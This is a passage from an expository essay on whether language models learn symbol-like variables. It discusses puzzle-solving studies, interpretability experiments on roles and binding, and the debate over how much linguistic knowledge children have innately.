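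To move eight disks, one moves the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the seven again. If seven disks take 127 moves, eight take 127 + 1 + 127 = 255. In general, *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and each attempted each size 25 times:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always right |
| 7 | 127 | Claude right less than 80% of the time |
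| 8 | 255 | Claude almost never right; DeepSeek-R1 right 18% of the time |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 almost never right |
| 10 | 1,023 | Claude's first error typically near move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | Claude's first error before move 50 |

Claude's results for seven and eight disks come from Marcus's reading of Apple's chart. The models did no better when the prompt contained the full method and they only had to follow it. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

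In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the results devastating and cited them as support for the argument he had been making since 1998. He thought it embarrassing that models fail at a puzzle that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn and that has solutions all over the web.

The Apple results don't fit the 1998 argument very well, though, because that argument concerned inputs with features that never occurred in training, and a language model's training data certainly includes the numbers 1 to 8 and the names of three pegs. Marcus now uses "outside the training distribution" more loosely, to include, for example, problems that are longer or rarer than those typical of the training data. Since developers seldom disclose that data, nobody can say in advance which problems qualify, and a critic can explain any success or failure afterwards by claiming that the data did or didn't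 include something similar.

Shojaee and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle, which takes 11 moves to solve with three pairs of people. They suggested that the river puzzle is rarer on the web. This explanation is plausible and would support Marcus, but they were guessing, because they had not seen the training data.

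### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests for the models' failures. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest mistake was that Apple's researchers had included river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and had marked the models as failing them. They later removed these puzzles. But the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, so the mistake does not explain the result.

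Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space for their answers or stopped early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Each move takes about ten tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Apple allowed 64,000. A 12-disk solution fits within that limit, at about 41,000 tokens. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550, or 4% of the allowance, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Models may still stop early, but that cannot explain an illegal move about 40 moves into a 255-move solution.

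Lawsen's third and more interesting point was that several models, when asked for a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for precise figures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student in a calculus exam is not allowed to use software to solve the problem. They also cited Searle's Chinese room to argue that using a tool well does not require understanding. But Searle would say the same about a perfect list of moves written without a program, so his argument is no reason to prefer one test to the other.

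The models may know the method but make occasional mistakes. However, accuracy fell more steeply than it would if they made mistakes at a steady rate. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks means solving it with seven twice, plus one extra move, so a model that is right 80% of the time on seven disks should be right about 64% of the time on eight. Claude was almost never right on eight. Small errors that build up from one step to the next could produce this steeper fall. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse after relabelling the disks at random to rule out memorised solutions. It reports that a model of accumulating random errors fits the results, and concludes that reasoning had not failed.

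Whether people's failures on the same puzzle excuse the models depends on what one expected of the models. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with complicated sentences to limited memory, and defenders of language models can fairly use the same excuse. Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replies that they fail for lack of memory, which computers have plenty of, and that nobody needs an artificial mind that makes careless arithmetic mistakes. This is a good reason to want more reliable machines, but it doesn't show that models lack something people have.

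### Solving random circuits with and without code

A better test would use problems that no model can have memorised. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, generated them at random. Each problem has a hidden rule consisting of many clauses. A clause names three of twelve switches and is active when all three are on. The output is 1 if an odd number of clauses are active, and otherwise 0. The model receives the clauses found so far and 32 examples, and has to find the next clause:

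1. For each example, check which of the known clauses are active. (The example states which ones to count, usually about half of them.)
2. Work out whether the number of active clauses is odd or even.
3. If the output doesn't match, the new clause must be active in that example.
4. Look for three switches that are all on in exactly the examples where the new clause is active.

The method stays the same however many clauses there are, but with 255 known clauses it takes about 4,000 small checks. There are 220 possible clauses, so a guess succeeds less than 0.5% of the time. Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort:

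| Known clauses | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code were server errors. Without code, both models could evidently follow the method on a small problem but not sustain it over a long one. This is the strongest recent evidence for something like Marcus's prediction, because it comes from much newer models than those Apple tested and does not depend on guesses about what they had memorised. The relevant range here is the length of the computation, since the rule stays the same.

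Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in view but took away the means of running it. On the next step, the models were right at most 0.4% of the time, so knowing the right program was not enough. Few people could run the program in their heads either, but a patient person could work through 4,000 checks on paper. The large models were also free to write out their reasoning, and they still failed.

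Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data.

Language models can also complete very long tasks if a separate program keeps track of the position. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. A conventional program asked a language model for one move at a time, showed it only what it needed for that move, and accepted an answer after repeated votes. The prompt included the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry it out.

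### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus's view has changed little since 2012, when he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning (training networks with many layers) was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He objected that it had no obvious way to make logical inferences. In 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. By 2025 he expected language models to remain useful for programming, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade, but denied that they were a direct route to general intelligence. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

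He now argues that the leading companies have done this without admitting it. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that recent models do much better when they can run code. The programming language Python has variables, and its operations apply to any value, which *The Algebraic Mind* said a mind requires. On this view, a language model that calls a Python interpreter or a search engine is a hybrid of network and symbols. The results with random circuits, published later, fit his argument well, since adding an interpreter raised Sol's score from 1% to 88%.

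The case against counting such systems as a vindication of Marcus is that *The Algebraic Mind* was about the machinery of the mind itself, and a tool is not part of its user's mind, just as a spreadsheet is not part of an accountant's. Connectionists never denied that computers are good at running programs. The interpreter also contains no knowledge of the problem. The network has to recognise what kind of problem it is, choose the variables and write the program. These are the steps that symbolic AI researchers found hardest, and the network learned to do all of them from examples.

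Connectionists partly anticipated this arrangement in 1986, when Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton suggested that people multiply large numbers by writing them down, so that each step only requires recognising a pattern on the page. A language model could use an interpreter the way people use pencil and paper.

Paper stores the digits while the person carries out every step, whereas an interpreter carries out the steps itself. This difference favours Marcus. The circuit experiments suggest that the interpreter helps by carrying out the steps, since the models could already write as much as they liked without one. Marcus therefore has good evidence that today's language models need help from a symbolic system for long, exact computations. He has much less evidence that the network that writes the program has no variables of its own, because a network could contain variables and still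 lose its place after a few hundred steps. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the network has variables, but researchers can look for them in its internal activity.

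## What structure trained networks acquire inside

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought requires representations with reusable parts, and Marcus argued that it requires operations on variables. Nobody can see whether a trained network has either of these by reading its weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers instead study the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it runs. A transformer computes a long list of them at every layer for each position in the text.

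In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) write that most theories count an activation as a representation only if it carries information about something and the network uses that information. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If a simple program can tell from the activations that the subject is plural, they carry that information, but the model might not have used it to choose the verb. When researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at choosing verbs, so it had been using that information.

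Causal patching is a more specific test. A researcher runs the model on two texts, saves an activation from one run, and uses it to replace the corresponding activation in the other. The researcher can then test a theory of what that activation represents by using it to predict how the answer will change. Kim and Lee's experiment on "a" and "an" worked on the same principle, though they adjusted an activation instead of copying one.

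### Roles and values in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patching to find out how Llama3-70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights, completes the patterns that Marcus had played to infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and a third with its last item missing, all made from randomly chosen tokens. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

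Take the prompt "cup lamp cup, fish road fish, door seven", which should continue with "door". Yang and colleagues propose that the model gets there in three stages:

1. **From words to roles.** In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the second "cup" draw on the first "cup", because the two match. They copy its place in the example, and not the word itself. The activation at the second "cup" now represents something like "same as the first item", which is the role A. The second "fish" gets the same role.
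2. **From roles to the next role.** In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt draw on the last items of the two complete examples. Both have role A, so these heads predict that an A comes next.
3. **From the role to its value.** In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the item with role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "door".

If the examples had been "cup lamp lamp" and "fish road road", the first heads would have matched the last item to the second one. The predicted role would then have been B, and the answer would have been "seven".

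To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues compared prompts like the one above with prompts like "lamp cup cup, road fish fish, seven door". The correct answer to both is "door", and the complete examples end in the same words. But "cup" and "fish" have role A at the end of the first prompt's examples and role B at the end of the second's. If the activations at those words represented only the words themselves, copying them from the second run into the first should change nothing. If they represent roles, the model should apply the ABB pattern to "door seven" and answer "seven", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the activations of a small number of early heads shifted the model towards that answer.

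When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads that scored highest for any one of the three stages, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, the probability fell that far only after nearly all the heads were off.

The model did not seem to be just copying. Many language models have heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it, but the heads that predicted roles were mostly different ones. The correlation between heads' scores for the two tasks was only 0.13.

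This is good evidence that the model uses something like variables here, though the patching covered only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The roles were also not perfectly abstract. The activations representing them varied somewhat with the particular word, whereas a variable in an ordinary computer program works the same way whatever its value. Yang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this variation may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, as people do with Wason's cards.

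### Training small networks from scratch

The study could not show whether Llama's enormous amount of training text or its engineer-designed layout had produced the roles. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller networks on only the pattern task, which let them vary the data and the layout separately. (Taylor Webb had also worked on the Llama study.) Each prompt had one complete example and two further items, such as "cup lamp cup door seven".

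To measure whether a network had learned roles, they averaged its activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same words. Then they took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average at that position and added the ABB average. The swap succeeded if the network gave the answer that the opposite pattern would require:

| What they varied | Least diverse data | Swap success | Most diverse data | Swap success |
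|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 200,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 10,000 words | Near 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that occur in only one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The result for 200 training examples is hard to interpret because those networks could not answer new prompts at all. Their examples contained at most 800 of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary, so almost every test prompt would have included a word absent from the network's training examples, and Marcus would have predicted failure in that case.

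The networks with a vocabulary of 100 words answered new prompts correctly, but swapping the roles hardly affected them, so they must have used another method. Li and Webb attribute their success to statistics about individual words. They then trained networks on words that always filled the same role and reversed those roles in the test. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, while networks with a large one still followed the pattern, although both kinds had answered ordinary test prompts correctly.

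A larger network did not acquire roles more easily. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the usual twelve-layer network learned to answer correctly while its swap success was still 0%, and it took about 6.5 times as long to develop roles. A two-layer network with under 1% as many weights took longer to answer correctly, but by then its swap success was 96%. Apparently only the larger network had enough capacity to answer from word statistics alone.

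Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols. Swap success stayed at 100% when each position had its own weights in the layers between the attention heads, and when the heads had to use the same calculation to select information and to copy it. It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the usual way of comparing two positions. Even a plain multilayer network with no attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as the transformer.

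Their conclusion that diverse data, and not architecture, is the main cause is too strong. The plain network shows that attention is unnecessary for this task, but that network still had built-in structure. It represented a word by the same list of numbers wherever it appeared, in the input or the output, and had connections that passed each layer's input on unchanged. Marcus's copying network, by contrast, had separate units for each digit, so it had no built-in way to treat a 1 in the last place as the same thing as a 1 in the first.

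The task was also a toy, and these networks' solution matched Llama's only in the first stage. They represented the two words of the unfinished example in different parts of the final activation, rather than using separate heads to predict roles and retrieve values. The pattern determined which part produced the answer. The test words came from the same vocabulary as the training words, so in the successful cases training had normally covered them. The experiment does not test the kind of case where Marcus's network failed, which was a digit whose value had never changed in training.

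### Keeping Alice's city apart from Bob's

A system that handles variables also has to keep several values separate at once. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. The pairings of names and countries change each time, so the weights cannot already contain the answer.

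Feng and Steinhardt found that the model adds one tag, a list of numbers, to the activations for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question, it finds the country with the same tag as Bob. Smolensky needed multiplication because he put every binding into the same units, where addition alone would not have preserved who did what. A transformer has separate activations for each word, so adding a tag is enough.

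They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to exchange the tags inside a model with about 30 billion weights. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original statements:

| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
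| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both pairs of tags restores the right answers because Alice's and France's tags match again. This result is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, and would be hard to explain if the model only associated words that often occur together. The tags are also fairly general. With three people and three countries, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing.

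But unlike labels in a computer program, which are either the same or different, these tags can be more or less similar, and the model confuses tags that are too close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model uses another method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models, reports that retrieving items by their order in the text works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models make up for this by also using the words themselves and more direct links to the answer. So while a program can look up the seventh item in a list as reliably as the first, these models apparently have several imperfect ways of looking items up.

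### Specialised heads and language units

The heads of a transformer all have the same design, and before training they differ only in their random weights. The division of labour among Llama's heads therefore came from learning, which fits the argument in *Rethinking Innateness* that a specialised part need not be innate.

Researchers have found other parts that work together this way. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a small language model should predict "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others keep the model from repeating it, and others copy the remaining name. Griffiths and colleagues report that such components recur across tasks and languages, but their combinations are often brittle. The one above stops working after small changes to the sentence.

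Such heads specialise in operations like copying and comparing, whereas Pinker's faculties specialise in subjects like living things or other minds. The closest parallel to a faculty is a group of units that supports language. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain research to find the units in 18 language models that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Switching off these units severely impaired the models' language, while switching off the same number of random units did not. They found comparable units for reasoning and for social understanding in only some of the models. So specialisation by subject can develop through learning, but there is little sign so far that a language model regularly develops anything like Pinker's full set.

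### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also succeed without acquiring the structure a scientist would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions.

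Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

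This is a clear reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions, but the training task did not require Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described before Newton was born. A network can predict the next position correctly by continuing the ellipse, without representing any force.

Experiments with the board game Othello are more directly comparable to the patching experiments. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Later researchers could tell from its activations which squares each player held, and when they changed the activations for one square, the model's next move became one that would be legal on the altered board. By Millière and Buckner's standard, the model represented the board. But when Vafa and colleagues retrained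 Othello networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had learned about as much of the board as their original task required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. Even after training, its internal map turned a circular orbit into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed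 representations of Newton's forces.

As with Marcus's digits, changing the encoding helped the network learn the general rule. The changes build in assumptions about space and time, but none contains the law of gravity.

### Does learned structure count as symbolic?

Yang and colleagues say their results conflict with the claim, which they attribute to Marcus among others, that networks need innate machinery for symbols. But they also see the results as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that abilities like these depend on some kind of symbol processing, whether learned or innate.

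It seems roughly right that networks need roles but that engineers don't have to build them in, though the two claims rest on different evidence. The roles found in Llama show only that one successful model uses them. Li and Webb's experiment is better evidence that roles are needed, because it included networks that lacked them, and these failed when the familiar words changed places. Both studies suggest that roles don't have to be built in, since nobody gave either kind of network a variable such as A. Marcus can still point to what the engineers did provide, such as a single code for each word, but he can't easily maintain that they had to provide the variables themselves, at least for simple patterns.

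Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network merely implements a symbol system. But unlike a spreadsheet, which adds a column correctly whether it contains rents or salaries, a network's reasoning can be affected by content. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model sometimes overrides it when the conclusion is false in real life. A purely symbolic description would miss such errors, so it is more accurate to say that these networks approximate a symbol system. Millière and Buckner say it is still disputed whether the approximation is close enough to count as a language of thought.

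Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the matter by following the neuroscientist David Marr in separating the problem a system has to solve from the process it uses to solve it. They think symbols are valuable for describing the problem. But since neural networks can now combine ideas and handle new sentences much as people do, the researchers argue that these abilities are no longer good evidence that the process of human thinking uses symbols.

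This argument works only if the networks achieve those abilities without symbols. If Llama succeeds because it has learned something close to variables, then people's similar success may still be a sign that they have variables too. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and they call for more research on how networks produce such behaviour. (Webb is one of the authors here as well.)

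A transformer trained on short computer programs gives some idea of what that research might find. It had to follow chains of assignments (such as a = 5, b = a, c = b) and report the value of c. Early in training it relied on shallow shortcuts, but it eventually learned a general method that works for any variable names and values, in which attention heads pass information from one line to the next. Millière and Buckner consider this a clear case of computation that does not depend on content, but they leave open whether it is as robust as a built-in rule.

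Griffiths and colleagues also point out that networks have shown these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, including human language and computer code. Li and Webb's training examples likewise came from a program that already contained the ABA and ABB rules, and most of their experiments used at least two million examples. That is nothing like an infant's experience, so these experiments show that learning can produce something like variables, but not that children acquire theirs that way.

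## How much knowledge must be built in before learning

Large language models learned to write fluent English from far more words than any child hears. A nativist can therefore argue that children need fewer words because they are born with knowledge the models lack.

In a February 2023 interview with the Harvard Gazette, Pinker granted that ChatGPT could write plausible, well-organised prose without the explicit facts and goals that people might have thought necessary. But he said that nobody needs half a trillion words to speak. Hearing that many would take about 15,000 years at three words a second for eight hours a day.

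Pinker had been more dismissive before ChatGPT appeared. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he wrote that AI systems worked only on problems that had enormous training sets and didn't require "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning". He was right about the training sets, but the claim about hierarchy has held up badly, at least for grammar. In "the key to the cabinets is", as in Elman's longer sentences, the verb agrees with the subject and not with the nearest noun. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, favoured the right verb in every sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one. People are right about 85% of the time.

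### A hundred thousand times as much text

In a published commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the linguist Bjarki Ármannsson and two colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 7 to 10 million words a year. By age thirteen, that comes to 91 to 130 million words, or about 10^8.

Meta said that it trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 1.1 × 10^13 words, about 100,000 times as many as the child hears. A child would need more than a million years to hear them all. (The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt, in another commentary, write of a model with "450 million years of input", which would take 300 to 400 times as much text as Llama 3 had.)

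Counting words exaggerates the gap somewhat, because training sets contain many duplicates. In his commentary, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind mentions a 61-word sentence that occurs over 60,000 times in one standard collection. The copies total about 3.7 million words, around as many as a child hears in half a year, but a model learns little from the later ones. Still, duplicates could hardly explain a factor of 100,000.

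### Training networks on a child's share

Developers may use so much text to teach models about subjects such as tax law and football, rather than because learning grammar requires it. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has tested whether models can learn grammar from less text by inviting researchers to train them on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. Much of the text is transcribed speech. The organisers score the models partly on how often they give the grammatical sentence a higher probability when two sentences differ in one detail.

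The winning entry in the first round, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel at the University of Oslo, got about 85% of these pairs right. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. The organisers reported that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn much of what these tests measure from about as much language as a teenager has heard.

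However, entrants could go through the text as many times as they liked. In the second round, in 2024, the organisers found a strong relationship between an entry's training computation and its average score. Computing power apparently made up for some of the missing text, though the entries also differed in other ways. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited training to ten passes.

Chomsky's example of turning statements into questions is a more direct test. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on fewer than ten million words from conversations with children. The networks learned a good deal about ordinary sentences, but, as Chomsky would have expected, their questions fitted the rule "move the first 'is'" better than the correct rule.

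The training task also affects which rule a network learns. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes earlier networks that were trained only to convert statements into questions and learned a rule based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the same data with a more realistic task, and these learned the rule based on sentence structure. In a related experiment, a network preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", even though its training text never contained anything between a subject and its verb. A general learner can therefore have some preference for structure, although these experiments used simple artificial text.

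Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match each frame with the words somebody was saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the recordings, it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of unfamiliar objects, its accuracy was only about 35%. The results are a promising start on learning what some words refer to, but the experiment did not test grammar.

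### Failures that more text did not prevent

Ármannsson and colleagues found a rule of Icelandic gender agreement that models had not learned by 2024. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model got 57% right, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the rule after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest online collection of Icelandic contains 2.6 billion. Models trained mostly on English may be applying English patterns to Icelandic, so the result is weak evidence about what a model could learn from Icelandic alone, though it is good evidence against judging how well networks learn language in general from their results in English.

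Lidz and Howitt suggest why models might need more text than children. English speakers can ask "What do humans need?", but not "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" The same restriction rules out "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". Linguists explain all three cases with one principle about which phrases a word can move out of.

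Howitt and colleagues gave a language model extra training on grammatical sentences such as "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model then followed the restriction in sentences that begin "It was", but stopped following it in sentences like the one with "easy". If a model has to learn the restriction separately for each type of sentence, it needs more examples than a child who treats all the types as one. Innate grammar might lead children to do this, but they might also notice what the sentences have in common.

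### Giving a network a bias without giving it symbols

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths, in a paper published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, found a way to give a network a preference for certain languages without changing its design. They call the preference a prior, meaning a set of expectations that a learner has before seeing any data. Their method transfers the prior from a symbolic program to the network's starting weights:

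1. The program generates an artificial language with a few simple rules. In one such language, every sentence might consist of "ab" repeated any number of times.
2. The network sees a few sentences, such as "ab" and "abab", and ordinary training adjusts a temporary copy of its weights.
3. The researchers' software tests this copy on new sentences from the same language, such as "ababab". It calculates how different starting weights would have reduced the errors, and changes the starting weights slightly in that direction.
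4. The software discards the copy and repeats the process with thousands of other languages.

McCoy and Griffiths found that a network that had first practiced on other languages could learn many artificial languages from a few examples, about as well as a program with a symbolic prior written into it. A network with random starting weights needed far more examples. As with Lake and Baroni's meta-learning, the practice helps with new languages of the same kind.

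The benefit for English was much smaller. After training on a few million words of speech to children, the network predicted words only slightly better than an ordinary network. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has objected that the method does not make networks much more efficient with data, which seems right for English. The prior may have been wrong, since nobody knows what expectations a child brings to language.

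The experiment still matters to the argument about innateness because it separates having a bias from having built-in symbols. The two networks had the same units and learning rule, and differed only in their starting weights. So even if children are born with a preference for certain grammars, it wouldn't follow that they are born with symbols. Fodor could reply that a symbolic program generated the practice languages, and that the starting weights may contain an approximation of that program.

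### Impossible languages

Chomsky has a different objection to language models. In a 2023 newspaper article with two colleagues, he wrote that they learn languages no human could acquire "with equal facility", so they cannot explain why human languages have the structure they do. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this by training GPT-2 models on 100 million words of English and on altered versions of the same text. These examples show the kinds of change they made:

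| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | the dog chased the cat |
| A new random order for every sentence | dog the the cat chased |
| One fixed order for all five-word sentences, another for six-word sentences, and so on | chased the cat dog the |
| Reversed order | cat the chased dog the |
| The verb's ending moved four words later | she walk to the old church -s |

The models learned ordinary English fastest. Bowers and the computer scientist Jeff Mitchell argue in their commentary that this proves very little. Random word order has no structure to learn, and a fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, so anyone would find these versions hard. The models learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell add that every learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so only the successes are informative, and these are evidence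 against using language models to model children.

In their response, Futrell and Mahowald point out that every altered version was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions are correct, because English was always the easiest, but sometimes only by a little. Later studies have also given mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to other languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it. But it did not favour word orders that exist over ones no known language uses, as long as the words of each phrase stayed together. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that models learned scientific text equally well forwards and backwards.

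The results therefore contradict Chomsky's claim of "equal facility", but they show that the models do not share whatever constraints limit human languages. Futrell and Mahowald claim only that the models have some biases that suit language. For example, words that help predict each other tend to be close together in human languages, as in "big brown box", and models trained to predict the next word learn such patterns more easily.

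Nobody knows how children would cope with these invented languages, since raising a child on one would be unethical. Adults in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language, according to Futrell and Mahowald. The neuroscientist Johan Bolhuis and colleagues note in a commentary that brain scans did show a difference, in a network that includes an area important for grammar. So people may process such rules differently, but they can learn them, which makes "impossible" too strong a word.

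Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest using language models' failures to improve them. A transformer can recall any earlier word in a long passage, which people cannot do. Limiting its memory might make it rely more on nearby words and so learn more like a person. Using failures this way seems more useful than asking whether a model passes or fails.

### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have usually supposed that children can consider only a limited range of grammars. Statisticians similarly used to expect that a neural network with enough weights to memorise its training examples would do so, and then fail on new ones. In practice, very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to training, which favours simple solutions without making others impossible.

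No known language has a rule that a word is acceptable only if it contains a certain sound an odd number of times. A transformer can represent such a rule but seldom learns it, because even a slight change to the weights would turn the rule into a different one.

This weakens the argument that children must be born with strict limits on grammar because no learner could succeed without them. Children may still have such limits, and their preferences may still be specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald accept both possibilities and say that language models "do not argue against innate biases".

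Futrell and Mahowald doubt that built-in grammar would let language models learn from as little language as children do. Researchers have designed networks that process sentences as phrases within phrases, and these need somewhat less text than other networks but still far more than children. Futrell and Mahowald expect more progress from better general learning methods, and they point out that formal linguistics has not produced a rival system that learns language as well. But children might have innate grammar even if nobody knows how to build it into a machine.

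### What children know before they speak

Children also have experiences that text leaves out, such as hearing tone of voice, seeing gestures and noticing what other people are looking at. Lampinen thinks varied experience may matter as much as the number of words. In one experiment, he and his colleagues trained some artificial agents to follow language while moving through a three-dimensional environment, and others on still images of the same environment. The agents that could move were much better at understanding new combinations of words.

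In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that children have something more basic than rich experience, because brains are built from the start to model the world. An animal estimates what is around it, imagines the results of its possible actions, and chooses one whose likely benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Mice do this without language and with brains about a thousandth the size of ours. On this view, children learn words quickly because they already have ideas about objects and other people for the words to describe.

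Tenenbaum's colleagues Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick showed how part of such a model could work. Their program reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a picture of stacked blocks, then simulates what happens next using rough physics like a video game's. It predicts people's judgements of whether the stack will fall. The same simulation can estimate whether bumping a table would knock off more red blocks or yellow ones, without any training on that question. In a later study, a language model translated descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for the simulation, and the results matched people's judgements almost as well.

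These programs are good evidence that a model of the world can greatly reduce the training needed, but they don't show that infants are born with one. As Tenenbaum acknowledges, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code for each simulation, which no one does for a child. His group's newer programs assemble a small model for each problem, but they get background knowledge from a language model trained on internet text that a one-year-old has not learned from.

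### Evolution as a form of training

Some defenders of language models reply that evolution was an enormous training run for children. In their view, training a model on trillions of words corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of natural selection plus a few years of childhood, so it is unfair to compare the model with childhood alone. McCoy and Griffiths' method similarly uses a slow process to set the starting weights and a fast one to learn a particular language from them.

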